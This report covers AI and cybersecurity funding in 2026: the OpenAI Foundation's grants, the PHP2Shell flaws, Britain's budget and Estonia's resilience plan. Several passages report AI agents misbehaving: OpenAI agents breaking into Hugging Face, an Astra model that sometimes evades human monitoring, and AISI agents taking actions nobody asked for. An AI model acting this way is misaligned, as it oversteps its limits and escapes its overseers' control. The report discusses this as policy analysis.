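- The effects of AI on young people, starting with independent research.

Zaremba reasons about cybersecurity much as CSIS does, and expects the Foundation to concentrate on important organisations with fewer resources. The Foundation also wants to prepare for new security problems from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work.

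The $130 million is about 0.5% of the $25 billion. The Foundation has not published how much will go to cyber. If the Foundation split the $130 million equally among the four areas, cyber would get about $32 million. That is more than twice the March grants to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and enough to pay around 160 engineers $200,000 each for a year.

The OpenAI Foundation does not appear to have named any cyber recipients since then either. In late September its home page listed recent work on health data, farming forecasts and voice technology but no cyber grant, and its link for the latest on AI resilience still led to Zaremba's essay. The utilities Zaremba had in mind therefore cannot tell whether to expect funding. Large grants take time to arrange, and a delay of a few months would be normal in most philanthropy. It matters more here because OpenAI describes the coming months as a narrow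 window for defenders.

The Foundation has shown that it can give money without tying it to a product. On 1 October it announced $50 million in unrestricted grants for 163 American non-profits that provide community services, arts or local journalism. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says recipients may choose any AI tool or none. On the same terms, a water utility could use a grant to hire an engineer, replace a controller or buy access to Anthropic's model.

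### How independent the Foundation is

The Foundation's wealth consists largely of shares in OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation kept about 26% of it, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The $25 billion pledge equals about 19% of that, so on paper the Foundation can easily afford it. But it cannot pay grants with unsold shares, and selling a large block in one company takes time and may lower the price.

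More worryingly, the Foundation might have the least money when its help is most needed. If criminals used an OpenAI model to shut down a city's hospitals, the company could face lawsuits, new restrictions and lost customers. Its shares would fall, leaving the Foundation less able to pay for protection against the next attack. A fund with shares in many industries would not have this weakness.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the findings of the work it funds. This is a small problem for most cyber work, since OpenAI gains nothing from a vulnerable water utility and may gain customers among secure ones. The conflict is greater in model safety. If an independent laboratory funded by the Foundation concluded that OpenAI should delay its most profitable model, and the company delayed it, the Foundation would lose billions.

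On the other hand, the Foundation appoints the company's directors, so it has more power than an ordinary charity to make OpenAI act on such a finding. Whether it would use that power depends on who its own directors are. In 2025, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. More directors without a role in the company would make its independence more credible.

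Zaremba compares AI resilience with how fire and electricity became safer through building codes, fire departments and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories. The comparison is good but not entirely flattering to the Foundation. Fire insurers provided much of the early support for Underwriters Laboratories, and they had a direct interest in finding dangerous products because they lost money when buildings burned. The Foundation's fortune, by contrast, depends on sales of the product whose risks it wants to reduce.

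### Profiting from a danger it helps create

Critics can argue that OpenAI trains models that make it easier to find and exploit flaws, warns that attacks are about to get worse, and then offers its own models as the defence. The company announced the $1 billion programme less than two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) named that accident and the attacks on water systems as the reasons for concern about utilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported the pledge alongside the launch of OpenAI's Astra model, which could sometimes evade human monitoring.

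The programme benefits OpenAI commercially. A county that builds its monitoring around Daybreak this winter may use up its credits in March. It would then have to retrain its staff on another company's system or pay for Daybreak at the half price OpenAI has guaranteed until the end of 2028. This is a normal way to sell software, and it is much cheaper than persuading thousands of counties one at a time.

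OpenAI's best reply is that attackers will get these cyber capabilities whatever it does. In July, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. If OpenAI stopped developing cyber-capable models, utilities would face much the same attacks slightly later, with fewer defensive tools. A company that adds to a danger should also help pay for protection against it, and OpenAI can provide model access faster than any other help. It can issue credits within days, while a utility may need months to hire an engineer. The 472 patches that Patch the Planet has added to open-source projects protect anyone who installs them, including people who will never pay OpenAI.

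This argument is a strong defence of giving defenders access, but a weaker one of OpenAI's part in creating the danger, because the leading developers influence how soon everyone else catches up. They show rivals which methods work, and rivals can train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. An extra year before attackers had such models would have helped utilities that need a year to replace their controllers a lot.

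OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many credits organisations have used and how many flaws they have fixed with them. It could also give part of the $1 billion as cash, which utilities could spend on staff, equipment or a competitor's model. The OpenAI Foundation already gives arts groups and local newspapers that freedom.

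## PHP2Shell, an emergency over flaws found with AI

On 21 October 2026 the small team that maintains PHP, the programming language behind most websites, released urgent patches for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. The emergency tested many of the new arrangements at once. AI companies had paid for some of the research that exposed the danger and had given the PHP team access to their models, and several organisations had kept the details secret while the team prepared the patches.

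News reports often said that 70% of websites were at risk. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) traces a similar figure, 69.3%, to a survey that counts only websites whose server language it can identify. That figure measures how common PHP is, not how many websites were at risk, and some PHP servers were much easier to attack than others.

### What the flaws allowed

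PHP limits the memory each visitor's request can use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, with the first flaw, a request that hit this limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-built data, which PHP would later treat as valid. The second flaw could let a request use memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Either flaw might let an attacker run programs on the server without logging in, and so steal data or change the website.

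The risk was highest on servers that run PHP inside Apache, a common web server, through the mod_php module. Barnes (2026) reports in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the PHP team had an exploit for these servers that worked before any of the website's own code ran. Even a carefully written website was therefore vulnerable.

### A problem known since 2024

In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem. The team suspected it might be exploitable, but nobody found an exploit, and other flaws seemed more urgent.

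The team did try to fix it, but each solution would have broken existing software, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions. Sistany's argument that writing the patch is seldom the slow step fits this case. More money would have freed up experts' time, but the team would still have had to choose between several bad options.

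The problem became urgent in August 2026. PHP had joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and the security company Calif began its audit on 30 July. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to exploit the problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. The security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. The Next Web reported that the audits that led to these discoveries used OpenAI and Google models.

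The models' contribution is hard to separate from that of their expert users. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives AI some of the credit for turning bugs that had seemed unexploitable into working attacks. Many other projects presumably also have old bugs they left alone because nobody could exploit them. They should recheck those bugs with current models, because attackers can do the same.

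The August reports are further evidence that people often find the same flaw independently. Wiz's report 13 days later is more surprising than Calif's overlap with OpenAI, because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme.

### The leak

From 11 August, fixing the problem was the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. They planned to release the patches on 22 October.

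| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the danger to PHP |
| 12 October | PHP reserves catalogue numbers for the two flaws |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The catalogue numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the patches |
| 23 October | A related flaw becomes public without a patch |
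| 24 October | Date of the first published evidence of a successful attack on a decoy |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws as exploited |
| 28 October | News reports describe a breach of a US government-linked network |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws |

PHP announced on 20 October that it would release patches the next day, but did not say what the flaws were. It reserved the right to publish sooner if the details leaked or attacks began (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The patches came out less than 23 hours after the catalogue numbers began circulating.

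The people trying to exploit the flaws were faster still. Amazon found several attempted exploits on the day of the release, the earliest at about 02:00 (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That was 11 hours after the numbers started to circulate and nearly 12 hours before anyone could install a patch. Amazon could not tell whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real website.

The attempt on 17 October, 67 days into the embargo, is more worrying because it came three days before the leak. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone who knew about them may have told the attacker, or the attacker may have found them independently.

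The PHP team had good reason to take so long, because the faulty code handles memory and errors for nearly every request and a hasty repair could have broken a large part of the web. The embargo also ended better than the one in May on the Linux flaw Dirty Frag, which became public before all its patches were ready. PHP's patches were nearly finished, so the team could bring the release forward by a day.

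### Closing websites and installing the patches

For most of a day, administrators knew that PHP had two critical flaws but could not yet fix them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, had advised organisations to consider isolating exposed systems (Radar Digital, *Critical PHP flaws require administrators' attention*, 2026).

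People suggested partial defences, such as switching off certain upload features, but a PHP developer quoted by Tsai said only patching would work. An intruder can also leave a hidden way back in that survives the patch. Closing a website for a few hours was therefore a reasonable precaution, although it cut off visitors, as an attack might have done for longer.

Large hosting companies patched quickly. WordPress.com announced that its sites were protected about six hours after the release (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). DreamHost had updated its whole network by the next day. A single company's technicians can protect many small websites this way, including those whose owners don't know what PHP is.

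Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how many servers received the patch, and one would be hard to make. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026), a guide for administrators, warns that PHP's version number can make a patched server look vulnerable, or the reverse. For example, a fully patched server running one version of the Ubuntu operating system still reports PHP 8.3.6, although PHP first fixed that series in 8.3.36. A scan of the internet for old version numbers would therefore count this server as vulnerable.

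Many servers also ran versions of PHP that the project no longer supports, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The flaws affected every version from 5.4, released in 2012, onward. PHP released full updates for its four current series and limited source-code fixes for three older ones. People using anything older had to upgrade or hope another supplier would provide a patch.

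The rapid response also depended on a few individuals. Ondřej Surý, who packages PHP as a volunteer, turned the source code into files that administrators could install on large numbers of servers. According to EconoTimes, he told The Atlantic that without this work, the updates would have taken longer and some administrators would have lacked the skills to install them.

On Monday 26 October, CISA added the flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to use and gave US federal agencies until Thursday to patch them. Agencies had more time than that deadline suggests, because the patch had already been out for five days. Amazon had recorded the first attempted attack on 17 October.

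### What the attacks achieved

Security researchers run decoy servers, called honeypots, to see what attackers try. The decoys had recorded millions of attempts by 22 October, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, but such totals are a poor measure of harm. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by the monitoring company GreyNoise, reports 209,276 attempts on the company's own sensors by 28 October, of which only two succeeded, both from the same internet address.

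Dividing two by 209,276 would not give the success rate against real websites, because many decoys only imitate a vulnerable server. For example, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attempts that the security company's decoys captured about 16 hours before the patch, but no exploit could have broken into those decoys.

Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity ran decoys with a real, unpatched copy of PHP, and they recorded an attacker running commands. This evidence, dated 24 October, showed that someone attacking machines on the open internet had a working exploit within three days of the patch. It did not show that the exploit would work on a busy website. Tsai links to an explanation by the computer scientist Steve Bagley, who says an attacker has to reach the same slot on the server repeatedly. This is feasible on a quiet test machine, but on a real website other visitors'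 requests keep changing which slot comes next.

If Bagley is right, the danger was lower for the BBC than for a little-visited website or the control page of an office device. Many such devices use PHP. Adrian Sanabria, a security writer, listed routers, storage devices and company appliances as examples. He advised treating them as low risk if they were not exposed to untrusted networks.

The most serious reported attack fits this pattern. The security company Dream said it had found traces on 25 October of what looked like a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign. The attackers had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. PHP2Shell gave them only the web server's limited permissions, so they combined it with a second flaw in the operating system's kernel. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) gives a slightly different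 count of 24 compromised firewalls and describes targets in four countries. The attribution to China is tentative.

### Who took part

The public record supports a role for these organisations:

| Organisation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Paid for the 2024 audit |
| OpenAI | Brought PHP into Patch the Planet, reported the problem itself, and gave PHP a model for checking reports |
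| Alpha-Omega | Helped PHP get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 |
| CERT-EU and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Issued advice and a joint statement |
| CISA | Listed the flaws as exploited and set a deadline for federal agencies |

Gold Eagle and Akrites both exist to coordinate this kind of repair, but neither has a documented role in this one. The Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not the earlier Mythos scan, with making the full danger clear.

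Money for staff mattered at least as much as the models. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the problem full time. It had added a developer in July to sort security reports and fix flaws, and another in September to make PHP harder to attack. Daubois (2026) acknowledged in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team still had a backlog a week before the emergency. Since 1 July, the team had published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports that were duplicates, did not describe vulnerabilities or could not be reproduced. Almost every finding was genuine in Anthropic's test of its OSS Scanner, but PHP accepts reports from anyone, and many senders check their work less carefully. Daubois says that ruling out a false crash report takes as long as confirming a real one.

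### Good defence or good luck

By late October many people thought the web had escaped mass attacks. SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". One explanation is that the system worked. Paid researchers found a way to exploit the flaws, the maintainers had patches nearly ready when the secret leaked, and the largest hosts installed them within a day or so.

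Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky, because the flaws were very difficult to exploit and none of the public exploits seemed to work. Wiz also knew of no working public exploit, although some of its partners had private exploits that worked against several targets.

The timing favours this second explanation. Attackers were trying to use the flaws before a patch existed, and many servers were still running outdated versions after one was released. If quick patching had been the main protection, the unpatched servers should have suffered mass break-ins, but nobody reported any. Some intrusions may have gone unnoticed, though a mass attack on websites would be hard to miss.

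Some of the apparent luck was restraint by Calif and Trail of Bits, which had working exploits but did not publish them. By contrast, attackers were using the published exploit for the Linux flaw CopyFail in less than a day. PHP2Shell was also hard to exploit, which gave administrators time to install the available patches and packages.

Despite the calm, PHP's October fix did not fully solve the problem. The related flaw that became public on 23 October had no patch until PHP's November update, almost four weeks later (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That update repaired seven critical flaws, including one caused by the incomplete October fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another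 flaw that reopened a similar route into servers. Even administrators who had patched correctly on 21 October had to patch again in November, with far less news coverage to help them convince managers that it was urgent.

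## Britain's £130 million programme and Estonia's plan

Three days after PHP released its emergency patches, the British government announced more than £600 million for AI, including £130 million for cyber defence. Most of the cyber defence money will pay for AI tools that find weaknesses and, eventually, fix them. In June, a group of Estonian officials, bankers and technologists had published a different plan. They assume that some attacks will succeed, and want the state to decide in advance which services must keep running.

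### What is in the British package

John Healey, the chancellor, previewed the spending on 24 October in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By the Budget on 28 October the total had passed £700 million, as Koopman reported in *Budget 2026* (2026). These are the lines for security:

| Budget line | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | Find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
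| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Build AI agents that defend networks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls |
| Public services | £24 million | Improve cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120 million | Test AI models and develop technical standards |
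| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a laboratory, £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |

The commonly quoted £130 million covers only NERV and the Cyber Shield. The agentic unit and the money for public services bring the total to £194 million, which matches the figure in the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026).

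HM Treasury describes the NERV Centre as new and the £120 million for AISI as additional funding. The government had already promised AISI £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so the Budget increases that by half. The Budget's cyber funding is also in addition to an earlier £210 million plan to protect the government's own systems, which Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* described in January.

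When British ministers launched a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, they highlighted £2.5 billion for military cyber capabilities, but the government had already committed that money in June, as Martin noted in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*.

HM Treasury's announcement gives no spending period for the cyber funding, although it gives a yearly sum for research on how AI will affect jobs. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wants its AI defence system to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. If the £130 million were spread evenly over those five years, it would come to £26 million a year.

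The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in usage credits, alongside the government's £100 million. As with OpenAI's $1 billion programme, the credits may cost the companies much less than their list price.

### How the Cyber Shield and NERV would work

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, is responsible for NERV and the first phase of the Cyber Shield. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) defines the Shield as a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response". When the agency published its plans in July, it was developing the Shield with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

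The main idea is to pair red AI agents, which look for ways into a network, with blue agents, which defend it. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* says the organisations that own the networks would stay in control of the agents.

Suppose a water company joined. A red agent might find that one of the company's pump controllers accepts connections from the internet. A blue agent could then block those connections, within limits the company had set, and send a description of the mistake to agents at other water companies so they could check for it too. Meanwhile, the NCSC would scan British internet addresses to see how many similar controllers were exposed. If attackers were using a website to control the machines they had broken into, the NCSC could have it blocked across the country.

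Some of the scanning already exists, but agents that can fix vulnerabilities entirely by themselves do not. The NCSC acknowledged in July that parts of the Shield would need significant research advances. It plans to begin with defenders in government and critical industries, then move to systems that companies can sell more widely. Of the Shield's £60 million, £25 million is for a challenge fund for British AI and security companies. The government will also explore a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try new products under a regulator's supervision.

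Agents that act alone can respond faster, which matters when an attack comes while no technician is on duty. But a mistake can be as damaging as an attack. A blue agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital computer may delay someone's treatment. AISI's accidents in July showed that agents can take actions nobody asked for, even when experts are running the test. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, pointed out that HM Treasury did not say when the tools would be ready or how far they would act without human oversight. It would be prudent to start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a connection, and to require a person's approval for changes to physical equipment.

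NERV has the simpler job of using AI tools to find vulnerabilities. This makes it the more achievable of the two projects, but others have to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

### Dependence on American models

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in HM Treasury's announcement, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Narayan argued that backing British science, chips and AI companies would make the country safer and create jobs.

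The events of June support this. Defenders in Britain lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 19 days because of a dispute that their own government was not part of. A national defence system that could fail in the same way would be a poor investment.

But the British package reduces this dependence only slightly. The NCSC intends to build the Shield in partnership with leading AI developers, and the strongest public models are all American. A security product that a British company builds around Claude or GPT will stop working when the model does. The £25 million challenge fund can pay for good software around a frontier model, but it is far too small to cover the cost of training one.

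Narayan's word "entirely" therefore allows for a more modest aim, ensuring that British defenders can switch models. They could keep an open-weight model on their own computers and use it, with somewhat worse results, while a better one was unavailable. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the government would have to decide whether to trust them inside critical networks.

### Weaknesses that nobody can repair

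The largest cyber item in the Budget pays for finding vulnerabilities. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Kevin Marriott of the security training company Immersive had already questioned in July whether anyone would act on the results of a national scan or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio said that most organisations the country depends on are held back by old equipment and slow patching, and may be unable to afford large-scale AI defences. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, also argues that success depends on execution as well as technology.

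The £24 million for public services does little to address this. Britain has more than 30,000 schools, so even if hospitals and local authorities got nothing, each school would get less than £800, enough for a day or two of a consultant's time.

The objection is weaker for some kinds of finding. Michael Jepson, who tests companies' defences for the security firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that the usual problems are weak passwords, missing two-factor authentication, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. Many of these are easy to fix once somebody knows about them. A water company can take a controller off the public internet in an afternoon, but replacing it might take a year. NERV could therefore do a lot of good by looking first for mistakes that owners can fix quickly. If it sends small operators long lists of flaws in products they cannot alter, they will face the same problem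 that open-source maintainers have had since April.

### Estonia's six policies

In 2007 Estonia suffered what Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues call the first national-scale cyberattack, and it has had to plan for attacks by a much larger adversary ever since. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026), they argue that AI has made attacks so cheap that most countries are now in Estonia's position, and that defenders cannot keep up by matching what attackers spend. They say a country should instead make each unit of defence more effective and ensure that successful attacks are not decisive.

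They recommend six policies, in the order in which a state should adopt them:

| Policy | What the state would do |
|---|---|
| Designate the Minimum Viable State | Choose the few functions that must not fail, and rehearse a fallback for each |
| Harden the National Trust Backbone | Protect the services on which digital trust depends until breaking them costs more than attackers can afford |
| Raise the security baseline | Enforce minimum standards, with stricter ones for systems the country cannot lose |
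| Defend at machine speed, lawfully | Give defenders legal authority to act before an attack, and review how they used it afterwards |
| Mobilise total cyber defence | Organise professionals, reservists, students and other citizens as one workforce |
| Defend democratic trust | Tell the public the truth about attacks before the attacker can exploit the confusion |

The order matters because some of the later policies depend on the first. The third, for example, would let a regulator suspend an unsafe service or force it into fallback mode, much as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. But suspending a payment system would be reckless unless people had another way to pay.

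The last policy is based on the view that hostile states often attack a democracy to make it look broken to its own citizens. A government that promptly explains what has happened reduces that effect. Prompt explanation need not conflict with coordinated disclosure, because a government can announce that a service is down without publishing the flaw that attackers used.

Four of the ten authors are officials, including Joonas Heiter, who heads Estonia's National Cyber Security Centre. Two work for banks, and two, including the lead author, work for Nortal, a technology company with government customers. People with the power to act on the plan have therefore already agreed to it, though it is a working group's proposal and not a law. Some of the authors would also benefit from it. Nortal could win contracts to strengthen public systems, and the officials would gain powers to intervene during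 an attack. A government adopting the plan should get independent estimates of the cost, although these interests don't make the advice wrong.

### Keeping payments working

The Minimum Viable State is the handful of functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state. The list has to be short because rehearsing a fallback for each function takes time and money. Most people could manage for a week without a planning applications website, but not without a way to buy food.

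To add payments to the list, for example, a government might first define the function narrowly. "The banking system" is too broad to protect completely, but a government can test whether people can buy food, medicine and fuel.

Next, officials would trace everything a purchase depends on. When someone pays by card at a pharmacy, the terminal contacts a payment processor, which asks the customer's bank whether the account has enough money. The sale can fail if an attacker disables the processor, the bank, or the telephone network between them. If all the pharmacies in a town use the same processor, having several banks does not help much.

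As a fallback, terminals could accept small payments without contacting the bank, store them and send them later. The pharmacy would risk not being paid, since the customer's account might be empty. If 100,000 people each spent €50 a day this way and 2% of the money never arrived, the loss would be 100,000 × €50 × 0.02 = €100,000 a day. That is a small price for keeping a city fed, but the government, banks and shops would need to agree beforehand who pays it. Otherwise, shops might refuse cards. Cash could be a second fallback if shops kept enough change and cash machines still worked.

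Finally, everyone would have to practise, because an untested plan may rely on a telephone number that no longer works. Officials could disconnect the terminals in one town on a quiet Sunday and see which ones failed, which staff did not know what to do and how long it took to return to normal.

A working fallback would also make patching easier. If customers can keep buying essentials while a bank's main system is off, the bank can install an urgent patch sooner and test it properly before reconnecting. Outages like those Jay Clayton blamed on the rush to patch would then do less harm.

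### Duties in Britain and the European Union

Britain is also considering more compulsory measures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had its second reading in January, would require regulated firms to meet minimum standards, report incidents within 24 hours and keep tested response plans, according to City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks*. The response plans are similar to Estonia's idea of rehearsed fallbacks. The bill would also regulate data centres and some companies that run other firms' computer systems.

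Elsewhere, ministers still rely mainly on persuasion. In remarks prepared for the launch of the December action plan, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that AI was exposing old vulnerabilities, that guardrails on AI would not be enough to fix them, and that security standards had to rise everywhere. But the only new legal obligation in the version of the plan that Martin saw was a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and some infrastructure operators. Ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Firms neglect security partly because other people suffer much of the damage, so liability could do more to improve it than another appeal.

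Duties also need people to enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) wrote that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed inspectors, but only four for thousands of mills. A regulator with too few engineers to check a hospital's response plan would have a similar problem.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 goes further by placing duties on the makers of hardware and software. It applies in Estonia, and to British companies that sell such products in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines.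 These reporting duties cover products already on sale, but the Act's main requirements, including secure design and free security updates for normally at least five years, do not apply until 11 December 2027.

### The evidence for tools, duties and fallbacks

The British government has published the most figures in support of buying tools. Two pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AI tools have also found 500 previously unknown public-sector flaws, according to a BBC interview with Narayan that Stan cited. Both totals would be more informative if the government also said how serious the flaws were and how many its older tools would have found.

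A separate monitoring service provides better evidence because it measures repair times. ITPro's *UK Government says it's 'cut cyber attack fix times by 84%'* reports the government's claim that the service cut fix times by that amount. Computing's *Government launches new cyber monitoring service as fix times cut by 84%* adds that weaknesses in the records that direct visitors to government websites could previously go unnoticed for nearly two months. One expert quoted by ITPro credited the improvement to doing the fundamentals well. The result may not carry over to private infrastructure, because ministers can tell a government department to fix something, while NERV may only be able to advise a water company.

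The best-known figure in favour of minimum standards comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security measures. The NCSC (2024) reported that businesses with the certificate were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. But businesses that choose to get certified are probably more careful to begin with, so making the certificate compulsory would probably reduce claims by less than 92%.

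There is stronger evidence that voluntary requests do not work. Ministers wrote to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, inviting them to sign a cyber resilience pledge. Fewer than 15, or about 4%, had signed when the pledge launched in July. These companies can afford good security, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain why so few signed.

The evidence for fallbacks comes from individual emergencies. Manual operation kept Minnesota's water safe during the July attacks. In 2017, researchers found a weakness in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian national identity cards, which people use to sign documents and log in to public services. The government suspended the cards' digital certificates until their owners updated them, but people who had a digital identity on their phones could keep using it. In both cases the fallback already existed and people knew how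 to use it.

Britain may be less ready. Martin (2026) reported in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that a House of Lords committee had found the country dangerously underprepared for crises that spread from one sector to another. The committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. None of the cyber funding announced in October is specifically for rehearsing how essential services would run without their computers.

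Fallbacks work whatever caused the failure, whether it was an unknown flaw, a stolen password or a bad patch. However, they cannot undo data theft. A hospital that switches to paper can keep treating patients, but it cannot get back medical records that an attacker has copied. Preventing such theft takes the patches and basic precautions that Britain is funding and the Estonian plan would make compulsory.

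## Why cyberattacks draw more attention than other AI dangers

Whether cyberattacks get more attention than other AI dangers depends on whose attention one measures. Britain's October Budget, for example, gave £130 million to cyber defence, £165 million to biosecurity, and £160 million to the AI Security Institute and a unit that will watch for AI agents operating outside their controls. The institute also tests AI's cyber abilities, but the split does not suggest that the government is focused mainly on cyberattacks.

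### The public worries more about politics and jobs

Chapman University surveys Americans every year about their fears. Its *Key Findings Survey of America Fears 2025* (2025) ranked cyberterrorism fourth, down from third the year before. Cyberterrorism ranked above biological warfare, which 52.3% of respondents feared, and AI replacing workers, which 49.2% feared, according to *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

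Americans' ranking of these fears changed in 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both above cyberterrorism. Chapman collected the survey answers in spring, before the July attacks on water systems, so fear of cyberterrorism may have grown since.

Polls about AI alone show a similar pattern. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about several possible harms in August 2025, political chaos worried the most people and permanent job losses came second (Davis, 2025). The radio station WIBC gives the figures as 77% and 71%. Worry about jobs has grown among young adults. In June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

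Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2025) reports a higher figure for cyber, with 85% of adults concerned. But that includes 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned, and people who worry about one AI danger often worry about the others too. The best evidence that cyber comes first is rather old. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2023 study in which cybersecurity was the leading concern about AI worldwide.

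Americans also take the most extreme danger seriously. In September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a similar result from a Politico poll that month. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. The 52% could have been thinking of hackers, bioweapons or propaganda.

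### What experts, companies and the press emphasise

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 dangers. The researchers also checked which of these dangers the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledge in public documents, and published the results in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). These are the five dangers that the experts expected to do the most severe harm by 2030:

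| Danger, most severe first | Companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or copying itself | 4% |
| Developers or states racing at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |
| False information | 16% |

Companies acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks far more often than the other four dangers. Among all 24 dangers, only discrimination ranked higher, at 41%, while 2% of companies mentioned AI acting against human goals. Across the full list, the number of companies that acknowledged a danger did not correlate with how severe the experts thought it was.

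Experts also chose weapons and cyberattacks as one of their three main concerns more often than any other category, though only 27% did so. The category covers biological and autonomous weapons as well as hacking, so experts may have had a pandemic in mind, while companies that write about it are presumably thinking of their own networks. The company sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, and the researchers gathered most of the documents before Mythos launched.

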